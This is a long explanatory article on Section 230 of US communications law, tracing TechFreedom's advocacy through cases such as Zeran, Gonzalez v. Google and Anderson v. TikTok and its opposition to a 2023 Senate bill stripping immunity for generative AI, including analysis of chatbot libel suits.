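# TechFreedom on Section 230 and Liability for Generative AI

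## What Section 230 says and who TechFreedom is

Section 230 is a provision of United States communications law that shields online services and their users from most lawsuits over material that somebody else posted. Congress enacted it in February 1996 with companies such as Prodigy and America Online in mind. Courts now apply it to search engines, social networks, online marketplaces and broadband providers. Whether it also covers what generative AI models write is unsettled. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls much of the question a grey area in *Generative AI and Section 230*.

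TechFreedom, which describes itself as a nonprofit, nonpartisan technology policy think tank, has defended Section 230 before Congress, regulators and the Supreme Court since at least 2018. Berin Szóka, a telecommunications and internet lawyer, founded it in 2010, according to Lawfare's *Berin Szóka*, and is still its president. He has written on Section 230 alongside Corbin Barthold, who directs its appellate litigation, and Ari Cohn, formerly its free speech counsel. The organisation is small. In 2024 it took in about $1.46 million, all of it contributions, and spent about $1.70 million, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Techfreedom*.

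Google is one of the contributors. Its *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* (2025) lists TechFreedom, without amounts, among the groups that receive the most substantial contributions from the company's US policy team. The connection is relevant because TechFreedom filed a brief supporting Google, the defendant, in the 2023 Supreme Court case Gonzalez v. Google. But the list is long and includes groups as different as the American Civil Liberties Union and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The connection is a reason to check TechFreedom's arguments against the statute and the cases, which readers can do because nearly all of the arguments are about text.

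### The statute

Section 230 grew out of two defamation cases. Defamation law treats a newspaper as a publisher, which is liable for a libel it prints as if it had written it. A newsstand is a distributor, which is liable only if it knew or had reason to know what it was selling. In 1991 a federal court treated CompuServe, an early online service that did not review what it carried, as a distributor. In 1995 a New York trial court treated Prodigy as a publisher because it used software and volunteers to remove offensive messages from its boards. Prodigy thus faced greater liability than CompuServe because it had tried to clean up its service. Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden wrote what became Section 230 to reverse that result, as Brannon and Holmes (2024) recount in *Section 230*, a Congressional Research Service report.

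Section 230, titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code, fills about two printed pages. Most of its effect comes from one sentence, Section 230(c)(1), which bars courts from treating the provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information supplied by "another information content provider." An interactive computer service is, roughly, any service or software that gives multiple users access to a server. An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online.

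The second definition limits the first protection. Because responsibility can be partial, a user and a website may both be information content providers for the same item. A company may also be protected as the host of some items but not protected for others that it wrote or made itself. Facebook had immunity for its users' videos but not for the original shows it made for Facebook Watch.

Section 230(c)(2)(A) separately protects a service from liability for voluntarily and in good faith restricting material that it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. Courts have also applied (c)(1), which has no good-faith condition, to removals, so defendants seldom need (c)(2)(A).

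In April 2018 Senator Ted Cruz told Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that Section 230 immunity depended on being a "neutral public forum". Szóka (2018) told the House Judiciary Committee in *Platform Responsibility & Section 230* that the law contains no such condition. He argued that Congress had let each service judge what is objectionable, which is the opposite of neutrality. He knew of no decision that tied good faith to political even-handedness. Szóka was right about the text. The nearest thing to Cruz's condition is a finding in the preamble that the internet offers "a forum for a true diversity of political discourse", and a finding imposes no duty.

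A third protection, Section 230(c)(2)(B), covers those who give others the technical means to filter material, and it has no good-faith condition. The security firm Malwarebytes relied on this protection when a rival, Enigma, sued over software that flagged Enigma's programs as potentially unwanted. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in 2019 that the protection does not extend to blocking driven by "anticompetitive animus". TechFreedom (2020) filed an amicus brief (a brief from a non-party) asking the Supreme Court to take the case. It argued that Congress included good faith in one subparagraph and left it out of the next, and that judges may not add it there.

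The Ninth Circuit had worried about companies that covertly block their competitors. TechFreedom replied that a company acting behind its users' backs falls under (c)(2)(A), which requires good faith. This reply addresses covert blocking, but it is weaker when a vendor openly labels a rival's product a threat and its customers cannot judge for themselves. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

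Most claims over online harm arise under state law, so the provision on state law matters as much as the immunities. States may enforce laws consistent with Section 230, but nobody may bring a claim or impose liability under a state or local law inconsistent with it, a rule lawyers call preemption. Section 230 does not limit federal criminal law, intellectual property law or communications privacy law, and since 2018 it has not blocked certain civil claims and state prosecutions over sex trafficking. Congress wrote no exception for defamation, physical injury or defective products, so a plaintiff with a claim of that kind has to show that (c)(1) does not cover it.

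### One bad review

Hassell v. Bird, which the California Supreme Court decided in 2018, shows who can be sued over a defamatory post. A Yelp reviewer posted statements that a business's owners considered defamatory. The owners sued the reviewer, who never responded, and won a default judgment. Section 230 did not bar that suit because the reviewer was the information content provider. The owners then sought an order requiring Yelp to remove the statements, but they lost because forcing Yelp to reverse its decision to publish would have treated it as the publisher of someone else's words.

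Small changes to the facts can change the answer. If Yelp had attached its own note calling the owners crooks, the owners could have sued Yelp over the note. Another user who copied the review onto a message board would have had the same protection as Yelp, since (c)(1) also covers users. A newspaper that ran the same words as a letter to the editor could claim Section 230 protection for the letter on its website but not in print. If Yelp had deleted the review, the reviewer would have had little chance of getting it restored by suing.

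### How courts apply it

In a (c)(1) case, a court asks whether the defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service, whether the claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and whether the information came from someone else. The defense succeeds only if the answer to all three questions is yes. The first is rarely in doubt.

The leading case on the second is Zeran v. America Online (4th Cir. 1997). An unidentified AOL user had advertised T-shirts celebrating the Oklahoma City bombing and told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them and received threats. AOL removed the advertisement when he complained, but a similar one took its place. He sued for negligence, arguing that Section 230 mentions only publishers and that AOL became liable as a distributor once he notified it. The court answered that distributing a libel is one way of publishing it. It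 read (c)(1) to bar any suit over a publisher's "traditional editorial functions", which include deciding whether to run, hold back, change or remove an item. The court thought liability on notice would push services to restrict speech and discourage them from policing their own boards.

Other federal appeals courts have largely followed Zeran, and it is the main reason Section 230 is so broad. It also left the plaintiff, who had done nothing wrong, without a remedy against the only party he could find. Justice Clarence Thomas, in a statement accompanying the Supreme Court's refusal to hear Malwarebytes, suggested that Congress might never have meant to abolish distributor liability. TechFreedom responded with a press release titled *Justice Thomas Garbles Section 230 in Unwarranted Judicial Commentary*. The Fourth Circuit, which decided Zeran, narrowed its own approach in 2022, when it held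 that a claim treats a service as a publisher only if liability depends on the content being improper, as it does in defamation. Several courts outside the circuit have declined to follow that holding.

Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2008, concerns the third question. The site matched people renting out rooms with people looking for them. It required every user to answer questions about traits such as their gender and sexuality, and about the traits they wanted in a roommate, and it built profiles and search tools from the answers. The plaintiffs said this violated the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against housing discrimination. The court held that the site had no immunity for its own questions, or for profiles and searches based on them. By contrast, the court said, an ordinary search engine provides a neutral tool and adds nothing to the illegality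 when someone types "white roommate".

This is the basis of the material contribution test, under which a service loses protection for content that it helped to make unlawful. Editing alone does not remove protection. A site that trims a user's post for length keeps its immunity, but one that cuts the word "not" from "he did not steal the money" loses it, because the edit created the libel. Szóka drew a broad lesson from the case in his 2018 testimony, arguing that protection depends on whether the site induced something illegal, not on how involved it was with the content. On that reading, a site may feature whichever user posts suit its politics and stay protected. The test is easy to apply to a compulsory questionnaire but much harder to apply where the service and the user each supply some of the words.

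### Immunity, defences and the First Amendment

Section 230 is valuable to defendants largely because they can use it early in a lawsuit. A defendant may ask the judge to dismiss the case on the ground that it fails even if everything the plaintiff alleges is true. If the judge refuses, the case moves to discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. In *The Future of Online Expression and Innovation Depends on Robust Section 230*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, Inserra (2026) puts the cost of a motion to dismiss at roughly $15,000 to $40,000, occasionally $80,000, and the cost of discovery and trial at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Even a company sure of winning may therefore find it cheaper to settle. The Ninth Circuit made the same point in Roommates.com, where it denied immunity but warned of websites dying by "ten thousand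 duck-bites".

These figures come from Engine, a start-up advocacy group that, like Cato, appears on Google's list, but the order of magnitude is plausible. The protection is less complete than the word "immunity" implies. Brannon and Holmes cite a survey of cases up to 2009, which found that almost all federal rulings on Section 230 came on a motion to dismiss or at summary judgment, and summary judgment usually follows discovery. The Seventh Circuit said in 2023 that (c)(1) is not an immunity but an affirmative defence, which the defendant has to raise.

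A Section 230 defence still differs from an ordinary defence on the merits. To defend a review as true, Yelp would have to find out what happened between the business and its customer. Under Section 230, Yelp only has to show that the customer wrote the review.

The First Amendment provides a separate protection. It limits what government may do, and Congress cannot repeal it, whereas Congress could repeal Section 230. Cohn relied on the First Amendment in TechFreedom's *House Bill 770* (2023), testimony against a Montana bill that would have barred social media companies from removing posts because of their viewpoint. He argued that a platform's choice of what to carry is editorial judgment, much like a newspaper's.

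For lawsuits over harmful posts, however, the First Amendment probably protects less than Section 230 does, as Brannon and Holmes conclude. Under the First Amendment, a bookseller is not liable for a libel he had no reason to know about, but he loses that protection once somebody tells him about it. In Zeran, Section 230 protected AOL even after it had been told about the posts.

A company that loses its immunity can still win its case, because the plaintiff must prove every element of the claim and often cannot. Roommates.com won in 2012, when the Ninth Circuit concluded that applying the Fair Housing Act to the choice of a roommate would raise serious constitutional concerns. In 2019 the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect Amazon from a suit over a defective product sold on its marketplace, but also that Amazon was not liable for the sale.

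### The claims plaintiffs bring

Four terms from tort law, the law of civil wrongs, recur in these disputes. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone to whom the defendant owed that care. Strict product liability makes a seller liable for harm caused by a defective product, even if the seller was careful. A design defect is a flaw in a product's plan that makes every unit unreasonably dangerous, rather than a mistake in making a single unit. Failure to warn is a claim that the defendant knew or should have known of a danger and did not adequately tell the people exposed to it.

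The name of the claim does not settle whether Section 230 applies. Zeran sued for negligence, and the court found his case indistinguishable from an ordinary defamation suit. In Doe v. Internet Brands (2016), the Ninth Circuit let a failure-to-warn claim proceed against a website after two men targeted its users for rape. The company had allegedly learned of the scheme from a source outside the site, and it could have warned its users without removing or changing any posts.

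## The Gonzalez v. Google brief of 2023

In November 2015, Islamic State (ISIS) attackers killed 130 people in Paris, including Nohemi Gonzalez, a 23-year-old American. Her family sued Google under the Anti-Terrorism Act, a federal law that lets American victims recover triple damages from terrorists and from anyone who knowingly gives them substantial help. The family alleged that ISIS had posted videos on YouTube, which Google owns, and that YouTube had recommended the videos to users based on their viewing history.

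A trial court dismissed the suit, and the Ninth Circuit affirmed in 2021. It held that Section 230 barred every claim except those over advertising revenue that YouTube allegedly shared with ISIS, and that those failed for other reasons, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Gonzalez v. Google LLC* (2023). The Supreme Court agreed in October 2022 to review the Section 230 ruling. It had never heard a Section 230 case, and it usually takes a question about a statute's meaning only when appeals courts disagree, but they did not disagree about recommendations. Barthold, in Reason's *Section 230 Heads to the Supreme Court* (2022), called the Court's interest "an ominous sign".

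### Hosting and recommending

By the oral argument on 21 February 2023, the family had narrowed its case. Its lawyer, Eric Schnapper, told the justices that Section 230 protected YouTube from liability for carrying ISIS videos, and that he objected only to YouTube recommending them (official transcript in Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He relied heavily on thumbnails, the small pictures users click to open a video. He argued that a thumbnail was partly YouTube's own content because it combines an image from the user's video with a web address that YouTube supplies. Several justices said they could not follow his argument.

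The US government drew a clearer line, arguing that Section 230 protects a service from liability for hosting somebody else's content but not for its own conduct in designing a system that recommends it. Malcolm Stewart, who argued for the government, gave the example of a job site that sends better-paid listings to white applicants and worse-paid ones to equally qualified black applicants. Other people wrote the listings, but the complaint is about how the site chose who would see them.

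Stewart accepted that YouTube would be immune for leaving up a video it knew to be defamatory, and he said that recommending the video would not make YouTube liable for its contents. Under his rule, a plaintiff would have to show that the recommendation itself broke some law. He expected few plaintiffs to succeed, and the government thought that the nearly identical complaint in a companion case, Twitter v. Taamneh, should fail. The rule would still have moved many disputes from immunity to the merits, where they cost more to defend.

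### TechFreedom's four arguments

TechFreedom filed its brief on 18 January 2023, six days after Google's, according to the U.S. Supreme Court docket *Reynaldo Gonzalez, et al., Petitioners v. Google LLC* (2022). NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, counted 47 briefs on Google's side, including TechFreedom's and its own, in *Summaries of Amicus Briefs in support of Google in Gonzalez v. Google* (2023). NetChoice's summary of TechFreedom's brief and TechFreedom's accompanying press release describe four main arguments.

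TechFreedom began by rejecting the idea that Section 230 distinguishes "platforms", which must be neutral to keep their immunity, from "publishers", which have none. Szóka had made much the same point to Congress in 2018. A rule against treating a service as a publisher would be pointless if it covered only services that never act like publishers. But neither the family nor the government relied on neutrality, so TechFreedom was answering politicians more than the plaintiffs. Schnapper said that it made no difference to Section 230 whether an algorithm was neutral, and Stewart agreed.

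The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, had just accepted a newer version of the same idea. In 2022 it upheld a Texas law restricting how large platforms moderate posts, reasoning in part that Congress, in Section 230, had determined that platforms "are not 'publishers'". On that view, the government may compel them to carry speech. TechFreedom replied that Section 230 does not override the First Amendment. It explained more fully in a later brief, TechFreedom (2024), that the court had confused a rule against treating platforms as publishers for purposes of liability with a finding that they are not publishers. This is the best of the four arguments. The Supreme Court vacated the Fifth Circuit's decision in 2024.

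The brief also observed that Section 230's critics want opposite things from narrowing it. Some blame the law for hate speech and misinformation, others for what they call censorship, and TechFreedom thought the contradiction "should give any serious person pause". This is a fair comment on Washington politics, but it has little bearing on what the statute means, and one group of critics could be right while the other is wrong. The Gonzalez family, who wanted damages, belonged to neither camp.

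Finally, TechFreedom predicted that narrowing the law would lead mainstream sites to remove more posts and leave less room for marginalised speakers, while fringe sites full of misinformation and hate would multiply. Barthold's article in Reason gives the reasoning. Without Section 230, he argued, some services would moderate almost nothing, as CompuServe had, and attract the worst material. The rest would delete a post as soon as anybody called it defamatory, which would help powerful people silence those who accuse them of corruption or discrimination.

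That is a plausible account of what repeal would do, but the government was not asking for repeal. Under its rule, a service would have stayed immune for hosting, so a company worried about liability could have kept a risky video up and stopped recommending it. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, came closer to the question before the Court. According to NetChoice's summary, its brief pointed out that services also use ranking to push bad material down, and that liability for ranking would discourage this.

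The article made TechFreedom's fullest case at the time on the line between hosting and recommending. Barthold compared recommending to a newspaper's choice of stories for its front page and argued that a service should not lose protection because its targeting is good. He also asked how a court could tell a recommended video from a Google search result. When Justice Elena Kagan put that question to Schnapper, he conceded that even an ordinary search engine could be liable for how it ranks its results.

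Google's side had a better textual argument than any of these. Section 230 defines interactive computer services to include providers of software that will "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", or organize it. Justice Brett Kavanaugh told Schnapper that, on Schnapper's reading, the activity that brings a website within the law would also disqualify it from the law's protection. Schnapper answered that this wording describes only one of three kinds of covered service, companies that supply software, and that YouTube is one of the others. His answer is grammatically possible, but it would give a seller of filtering software more freedom to sort content than a website that hosts the content.

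### What a non-decision proves

On 18 May 2023 the Court decided both cases. In Twitter v. Taamneh, the relatives of a man killed in an attack on an Istanbul nightclub had sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding ISIS. The Court held that their complaint did not state a claim for aiding and abetting. In Gonzalez, the Court issued a three-page unsigned opinion, noting the family's concession that its allegations were materially the same as those in Taamneh. The complaint therefore seemed to contain "little, if any, plausible claim for relief", and the Court declined to address the Section 230 question. It vacated the Ninth Circuit's judgment and sent the case back for reconsideration in light of Taamneh.

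Two months later, in a Ninth Circuit brief, TechFreedom (2023) argued that this silence favoured its side. It called Gonzalez "the dog that didn't bark", after the Sherlock Holmes story, and described the outcome as a "tacit acknowledgement" that Section 230 broadly protects publishing. In the Ninth Circuit case, users had sued Facebook, Apple and Google over casino-style apps that they said were illegal gambling. They argued, among other things, that the companies had helped the apps' developers by giving them data on how the apps performed. TechFreedom compared such data to an editor's suggestions to a writer, and said that courts could no more measure degrees of help than degrees of recommendation.

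Some evidence supports this reading. The justices had taken the case without a disagreement among the appeals courts, and Twitter had asked them to hear Taamneh only if they also heard Gonzalez, so they were probably interested in Section 230. At the argument they were hard on the government. Kavanaugh predicted that lawsuits would be "non-stop". Kagan said that a service cannot present content without choosing how to present it, and that suits like this one attack those choices.

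But Holmes could infer something from the dog's silence because he had no other explanation for it. The Court explained its own silence by saying that the complaint would probably fail anyway. Justice Amy Coney Barrett had raised that possibility with both Schnapper and Stewart, and Stewart had agreed that the Court could send the case back without deciding the Section 230 question. *The U.S. Supreme Court Punts on Section 230 in Gonzalez v. Google* (Inside Class Actions, 2023) described the opinion as avoiding the issue entirely. TechFreedom suggested, as an aside, that the Ninth Circuit might leave Section 230 "on the shelf" and dismiss the casino claims because hosting an illegal app is not necessarily illegal. If the Ninth Circuit had done so, nobody could sensibly have treated its decision as a ruling on immunity.

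TechFreedom also quoted the transcript selectively. It quoted Justice Sonia Sotomayor asking how to draw the line and saying that this was where her colleagues "seem to be suffering". In her next sentence, she told Stewart that it "seems logical" that some affirmative acts by a service should fall outside Section 230, and she later said that a dating site which built a discriminatory search engine should be liable. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson suggested that (c)(1) protects services only from claims that they failed to block or remove something, and does not cover recommendations at all. Kagan asked why the tech industry "gets a pass" when other industries have to bear the costs of their conduct, though she doubted whether the Court, rather than Congress, should change that.

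The oral argument therefore suggests only that several justices disliked the proposed lines and that some preferred to leave the problem to Congress. It does not support TechFreedom's claim that the Court had "effectively concluded" that no workable line exists. The Court also vacated the ruling that TechFreedom had asked it to uphold. The earlier appellate decisions protecting recommendations stayed in force with the same authority as before.

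### Anderson v. TikTok

The Supreme Court did not decide in Gonzalez whether Section 230 protects recommendations, but in August 2024 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and nearby states, held that it did not protect TikTok's. Tawainna Anderson, who had filed an amicus brief in Gonzalez, sued TikTok after her ten-year-old daughter, Nylah, died after trying a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. Anderson alleged that TikTok's algorithm had put a video of the challenge on Nylah's For You page, the feed that TikTok selects for each user.

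The Third Circuit's reasoning is the strongest objection to TechFreedom's position, because it starts from something TechFreedom believes. The month before, in Moody v. NetChoice, the Supreme Court had considered the Texas law and a similar one from Florida. It said that a platform engages in its own expression when it selects and orders other people's posts. TechFreedom (2021) had backed NetChoice's challenge to the Florida law in the lower court. Section 230 protects a service only for information provided by another. The Third Circuit panel wrote that if curating a feed is the platform's own speech under the First Amendment, "it follows that doing so amounts to first-party speech under [Section] 230, too".

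TechFreedom and the Media Law Resource Center, a membership group for media organisations and their lawyers, asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case. They argued that the panel's reasoning would leave Section 230(c)(1) protecting nothing. Under Moody, a platform's decision to host or block a post is expression just as much as its decision to recommend one, so if a platform loses Section 230 protection for its own expression, it loses protection for hosting too. The panel had said in a footnote that it was not ruling on hosting, which TechFreedom took as a sign that the rule had no coherent boundary.

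They also argued that the two protections overlap. A website can be speaking when it chooses what to carry and still be immune from liability for what other people wrote. Justice Neil Gorsuch had drawn a similar distinction during the Gonzalez argument, in the exchange where he raised AI-written text. He said that First Amendment law might treat choosing content as providing it, but that Section 230 seems to classify it as something else.

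This reply defeats the panel's inference, because a newspaper expresses itself by choosing which readers' letters to print, but the letters are still the readers' speech. Moody does not mention Section 230. It also left open whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, with no editorial standards behind them, count as expression, so it is weak support for a ruling about TikTok's algorithm. The panel nevertheless relied on it in a footnote to set aside eight earlier appellate rulings because they pre-dated Moody.

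It is less effective against the result in Anderson. TechFreedom wanted the court to follow Force v. Facebook (2019), in which the Second Circuit held that matching content to users' interests is an ordinary part of publishing. Force also applied the material contribution test, which works well for libel because a libel is unlawful whoever reads it. But a video of somebody holding their breath or choking themselves may be lawful. Anderson's complaint was that TikTok sent it to a ten-year-old, and no third party made that decision. TechFreedom answers that courts cannot separate a For You page from a news feed or the top of a homepage. These do lie on a continuum, but courts draw lines on continuums in much of tort law. The harder question is whether Section 230 gives them any basis for drawing one here, and TechFreedom probably has the stronger textual argument.

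Other courts have disagreed with Anderson, so whether Section 230 covers a recommendation now depends partly on where the plaintiff sues. In M.P. v. Meta, decided in February 2025, the daughter of a pastor murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting claimed that Facebook's algorithm had radicalised the killer by feeding him racist material. The Fourth Circuit, which had narrowed its approach to Section 230 just over two years earlier, held that the law barred her claims because sorting and arranging posts is part of publishing them. One judge dissented in part. A New York appeals court also ruled for the platforms that July in Patterson v. Meta, a case in which TechFreedom has since filed a brief.

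## The 2023 bill to remove Section 230 immunity for generative AI

In the cases about recommendations, everyone agreed that a user had made the video or post, but with generative AI, people dispute who made the content. Section 230(c)(1) requires that the content come from "another", and it is not obvious that ChatGPT's answers do, rather than coming from its developer, OpenAI. In June 2023 two senators introduced S. 1993, a bill to take generative AI out of Section 230, and TechFreedom organised a coalition letter against it. How much the bill would have changed depends on what the law already covers.

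### Who provides a chatbot's answer?

Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230, both think that it does not cover what a chatbot writes. According to Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, Cox said in 2023 that a service loses immunity if it helped create or develop the content, so when ChatGPT writes something illegal, "Section 230 will not be a defense". Legislators' later opinions do not bind courts, but this view follows the statute's definition of an information content provider, which includes anyone responsible even "in part" for creating content.

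Matt Perault, a technology policy scholar, reached the same conclusion in Lawfare in February 2023, but he worried about the consequences. He expected companies facing suits in every state to restrict their models, suppress lawful speech and leave the market to firms as rich as Google. GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* notes that Justice Gorsuch also suggested at the Gonzalez argument that chatbots would fall outside Section 230. His remark carries little legal weight because he made it while introducing a question about YouTube's recommendations, and the case involved no chatbot.

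Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, argued the opposite in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools*. She wrote that ChatGPT builds its answers from other people's writing on the web and produces nothing until a user prompts it. She compared ChatGPT to the blank "additional comments" box on Roommates.com, which the Ninth Circuit treated as a neutral tool even when users entered discriminatory comments. In the comments under her article, she conceded that her point about other people's writing was not her best and relied more on the user's prompt.

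Neither point fits how a chatbot comes to libel someone. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where’s the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, explain that language models predict which words should come next and do not generally copy text. One version of ChatGPT falsely stated that Lemley, a law professor, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets. He had written academic articles about trade secrets, and the model may have learned to associate him with the subject. A chatbot can therefore make an accusation that nobody has made before, including the user who asked what the person had done wrong.

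A company might argue instead that the chatbot is itself the other "information content provider". Eugene Volokh, a law professor who studies AI libel, objected that this would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone", since nobody can sue a chatbot. Miers has since changed her mind, telling Reason that chatbots express their developers' editorial choices, so the developers are at least partial creators and Section 230 does not protect them. She now favours a new immunity designed for generative AI.

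The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) takes a middle position. It argues that Section 230 protects a company whose AI merely aggregates existing information, even defamatory information, but not one whose AI fabricates it. When a user and a model each supply part of the content, protection depends on which of them contributed what makes it harmful. This is probably the best reading of the statute, because the material contribution test has always been about who made the content unlawful, whatever the software. It also means that whether Section 230 covers AI can only be answered case by case.

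### One false statement in three forms

Suppose a user writes on a forum that Jane Doe, an honest accountant, embezzled from her clients. Doe can sue the user, but Section 230 protects the forum.

A search engine then shows the same sentence in the snippet under its link to the forum. Section 230 probably protects the search engine too. In O'Kroley v. Fastcase, the Sixth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Google from liability for snippets it generated automatically from third-party pages.

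Finally, somebody asks a chatbot who Jane Doe is, and it answers that she embezzled from her clients. If the chatbot was quoting the forum, its owner has a good claim to the same protection as the search engine, but probably has no such claim if the chatbot invented the crime. The case is harder if the chatbot attached Doe's name to a true report about a different accountant, because every element came from the web but the chatbot created the libel by combining them.

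A Munich court ruled on a mix-up of this kind in 2026. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had confused two publishers with disreputable companies and connected them to scams. None of the linked pages made that connection, and the court treated the overview as Google's own content, according to Techdirt's *liability*. The court applied German law, but Volokh, in a post that appears in Spill's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany Allowing Liability Against Google AI*, thought American law would also expose Google to liability for its AI where it would not for ordinary search.

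### What American courts have decided

As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have directly decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's own answer. In August, the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) still called the question one of first impression.

One reason is that defendants have not always raised Section 230. In Walters v. OpenAI, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to embezzlement. OpenAI chose not to invoke Section 230, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, and still won in May 2025. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's summary, the Georgia court found that ChatGPT's disclaimers kept reasonable readers from taking the output as fact, and that OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors showed it had not been negligent. A company that can win on other grounds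 has little reason to risk a bad precedent on immunity. But a California Assembly resolution, LegiScan's *CA AR117*, criticises technology companies for beginning to claim immunity for chatbot output in court, so a court may rule on the question soon.

In July 2026, a Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's AI libel suit against Google, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. The refusal does not establish that Google is liable. Volokh and Bambauer also point out in *Can AI Libel You?* that Delaware's pleading rules are unusually permissive.

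The closest thing to a decision on Section 230 is Bouck v. Meta, in which investors had lost money on a Chinese penny stock after clicking on fraudulent Facebook and Instagram ads. They alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that rewrites ads with generative AI. A Reuters journalist had tested the tool by requesting an ad that offered 10% weekly returns. It wrote new lines, including "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?"

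In March 2026 Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal trial court for northern California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He wrote that the scammers had inspired such language but that it was "still the creation of Meta", according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026). On the same day he dismissed a very similar suit, Suddeth v. Meta, because those plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had amplified the scammers' advertisements.

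The two rulings show how a court can distinguish writing content from distributing it without a new statute. But the Bouck ruling addressed only the plaintiffs' allegations, and the plaintiffs lost in June. The judge reasoned that if Meta had helped write the false statements, the case was really about securities fraud, and federal law barred the plaintiffs from bringing it under state law. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, describes this as a familiar pattern in which the argument that defeats a Section 230 defense then defeats the claim.

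### What S. 1993 said

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act on 14 June 2023. AGORA's *A bill to waive immunity under section 230 of the Communications Act* (2023) gives the text, which consists of one exception and one definition.

The exception would have applied to any civil claim or criminal charge over conduct that "involves the use or provision" of generative AI by an interactive computer service. "Provision" would have covered offering an AI tool to users, and "use" would have covered a company's own use of AI, for instance to rank posts. Because the conduct only had to involve generative AI, the exception would have applied even if the AI had not written the unlawful words, or any words. The bill would not have created new liability, and plaintiffs would still have had to prove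 their claims.

The bill defined generative AI as a system "capable of generating novel text, video, images, audio, and other media" from prompts or other data that a person provides. The definition depends on what a system can do, not on what it did in the case at hand. Few judges would have accepted a very literal reading of the "and," under which one system might have to produce every kind of media to qualify. That reading would have excluded the text-only ChatGPT of June 2023.

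The bill's exception covered claims under "Federal or State law". Defamation and negligence are state claims, so an exception for federal law alone would have done little to help most victims.

The bill kept one protection, (c)(2)(A), which covers removing objectionable material in good faith. It did not keep (c)(2)(B), which protects suppliers of filtering tools and which TechFreedom had defended in the Malwarebytes case. A company selling an AI-based parental filter could therefore have lost that protection. The coalition letter does not mention this consequence.

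*Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023), a press release from Senator Josh Hawley's office, gives the sponsors' reasons for the bill. Their main example was deepfakes, realistic false images that can ruin the lives of people who never did or said what the images show. They wanted courts to hold accountable the companies complicit in this harm. Hawley said that Congress should not repeat with AI the mistake it had made with social media, and that victims deserved the chance to sue. Blumenthal wanted AI companies to take responsibility for their business decisions while they were still developing their products, and called the bill a first step towards wider regulation. According to the release, all three witnesses at the senators' hearing in May, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had agreed that Congress needed to act.

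On the Senate floor that December, Hawley made a more populist case. He called Section 230 a government subsidy to companies that censor people they dislike, and said his bill would let parents sue those companies on the same terms as they can sue any other business.

The sponsors also said that the bill would merely "clarify" the law. If Cox and Wyden are right that a company already has no immunity for what its model invents, the bill would have changed nothing on that point. It would then have mostly affected the cases that worried the coalition, in which a user supplied the unlawful part and AI played a lesser role.

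### The coalition letter

TechFreedom and 13 other organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders on 11 December 2023, with Ari Cohn as the contact. The signatories ranged from the American Civil Liberties Union to Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group. CCIA (2023), a technology trade association that also signed, published the letter in full. The signatories take no side on whether Section 230 covers AI outputs, so the letter is not evidence that TechFreedom thinks chatbots have immunity. They note that even Section 230's supporters disagree, citing Miers on one side and Cox, Wyden and Perault on the other, and ask Congress not to cut the debate short.

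The letter's main objection is that the bill's definition is too broad. It could cover predictive text, autocorrect and perhaps spellcheckers, and a social network that offered any of these might become liable for all its users' posts. In TechFreedom's press release, Cohn said that the bill "draws a line with a backhoe rather than a scalpel". The criticism is fair, but the letter overstates the risk, because the bill required the conduct behind the claim to involve AI. If a user typed a libel unaided and the site merely hosted it, an autocomplete feature elsewhere on the site should not have mattered. If the site had used generative AI to recommend the post, however, the exception might well have applied.

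The letter's best example is a musician who writes libellous lyrics and has an AI tool sing them. The musician alone wrote the lie, but the company behind the tool would lose its immunity because the lawsuit would involve the "use or provision" of generative AI. The company might lose immunity even if the musician never used the synthetic voice, because the tool was capable of producing one. It could still argue that it didn't know what the lyrics said, and might well win, but only after paying to defend itself.

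Cohn argued from cases like this that generative AI is "a tool like any other" and that no safeguard can prevent all misuse. He called making toolmakers liable for what others deliberately do with their tools "a cure worse than the disease", and said it would encourage misuse because plaintiffs would pursue rich companies instead of the culprits.

The principle works for the musician, but it does not apply to Lemley's false trade-secrets judgment, where nobody misused anything. It is also too broad for deepfakes. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, reports that three Tennessee teenagers are suing xAI, alleging that its Grok chatbot turned photographs of them into sexual abuse material. If users do this often and a developer could cheaply stop most of it, being unable to stop all of it is a poor excuse. Miers's version is better because she would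 excuse companies whose reasonable safeguards a user deliberately got around.

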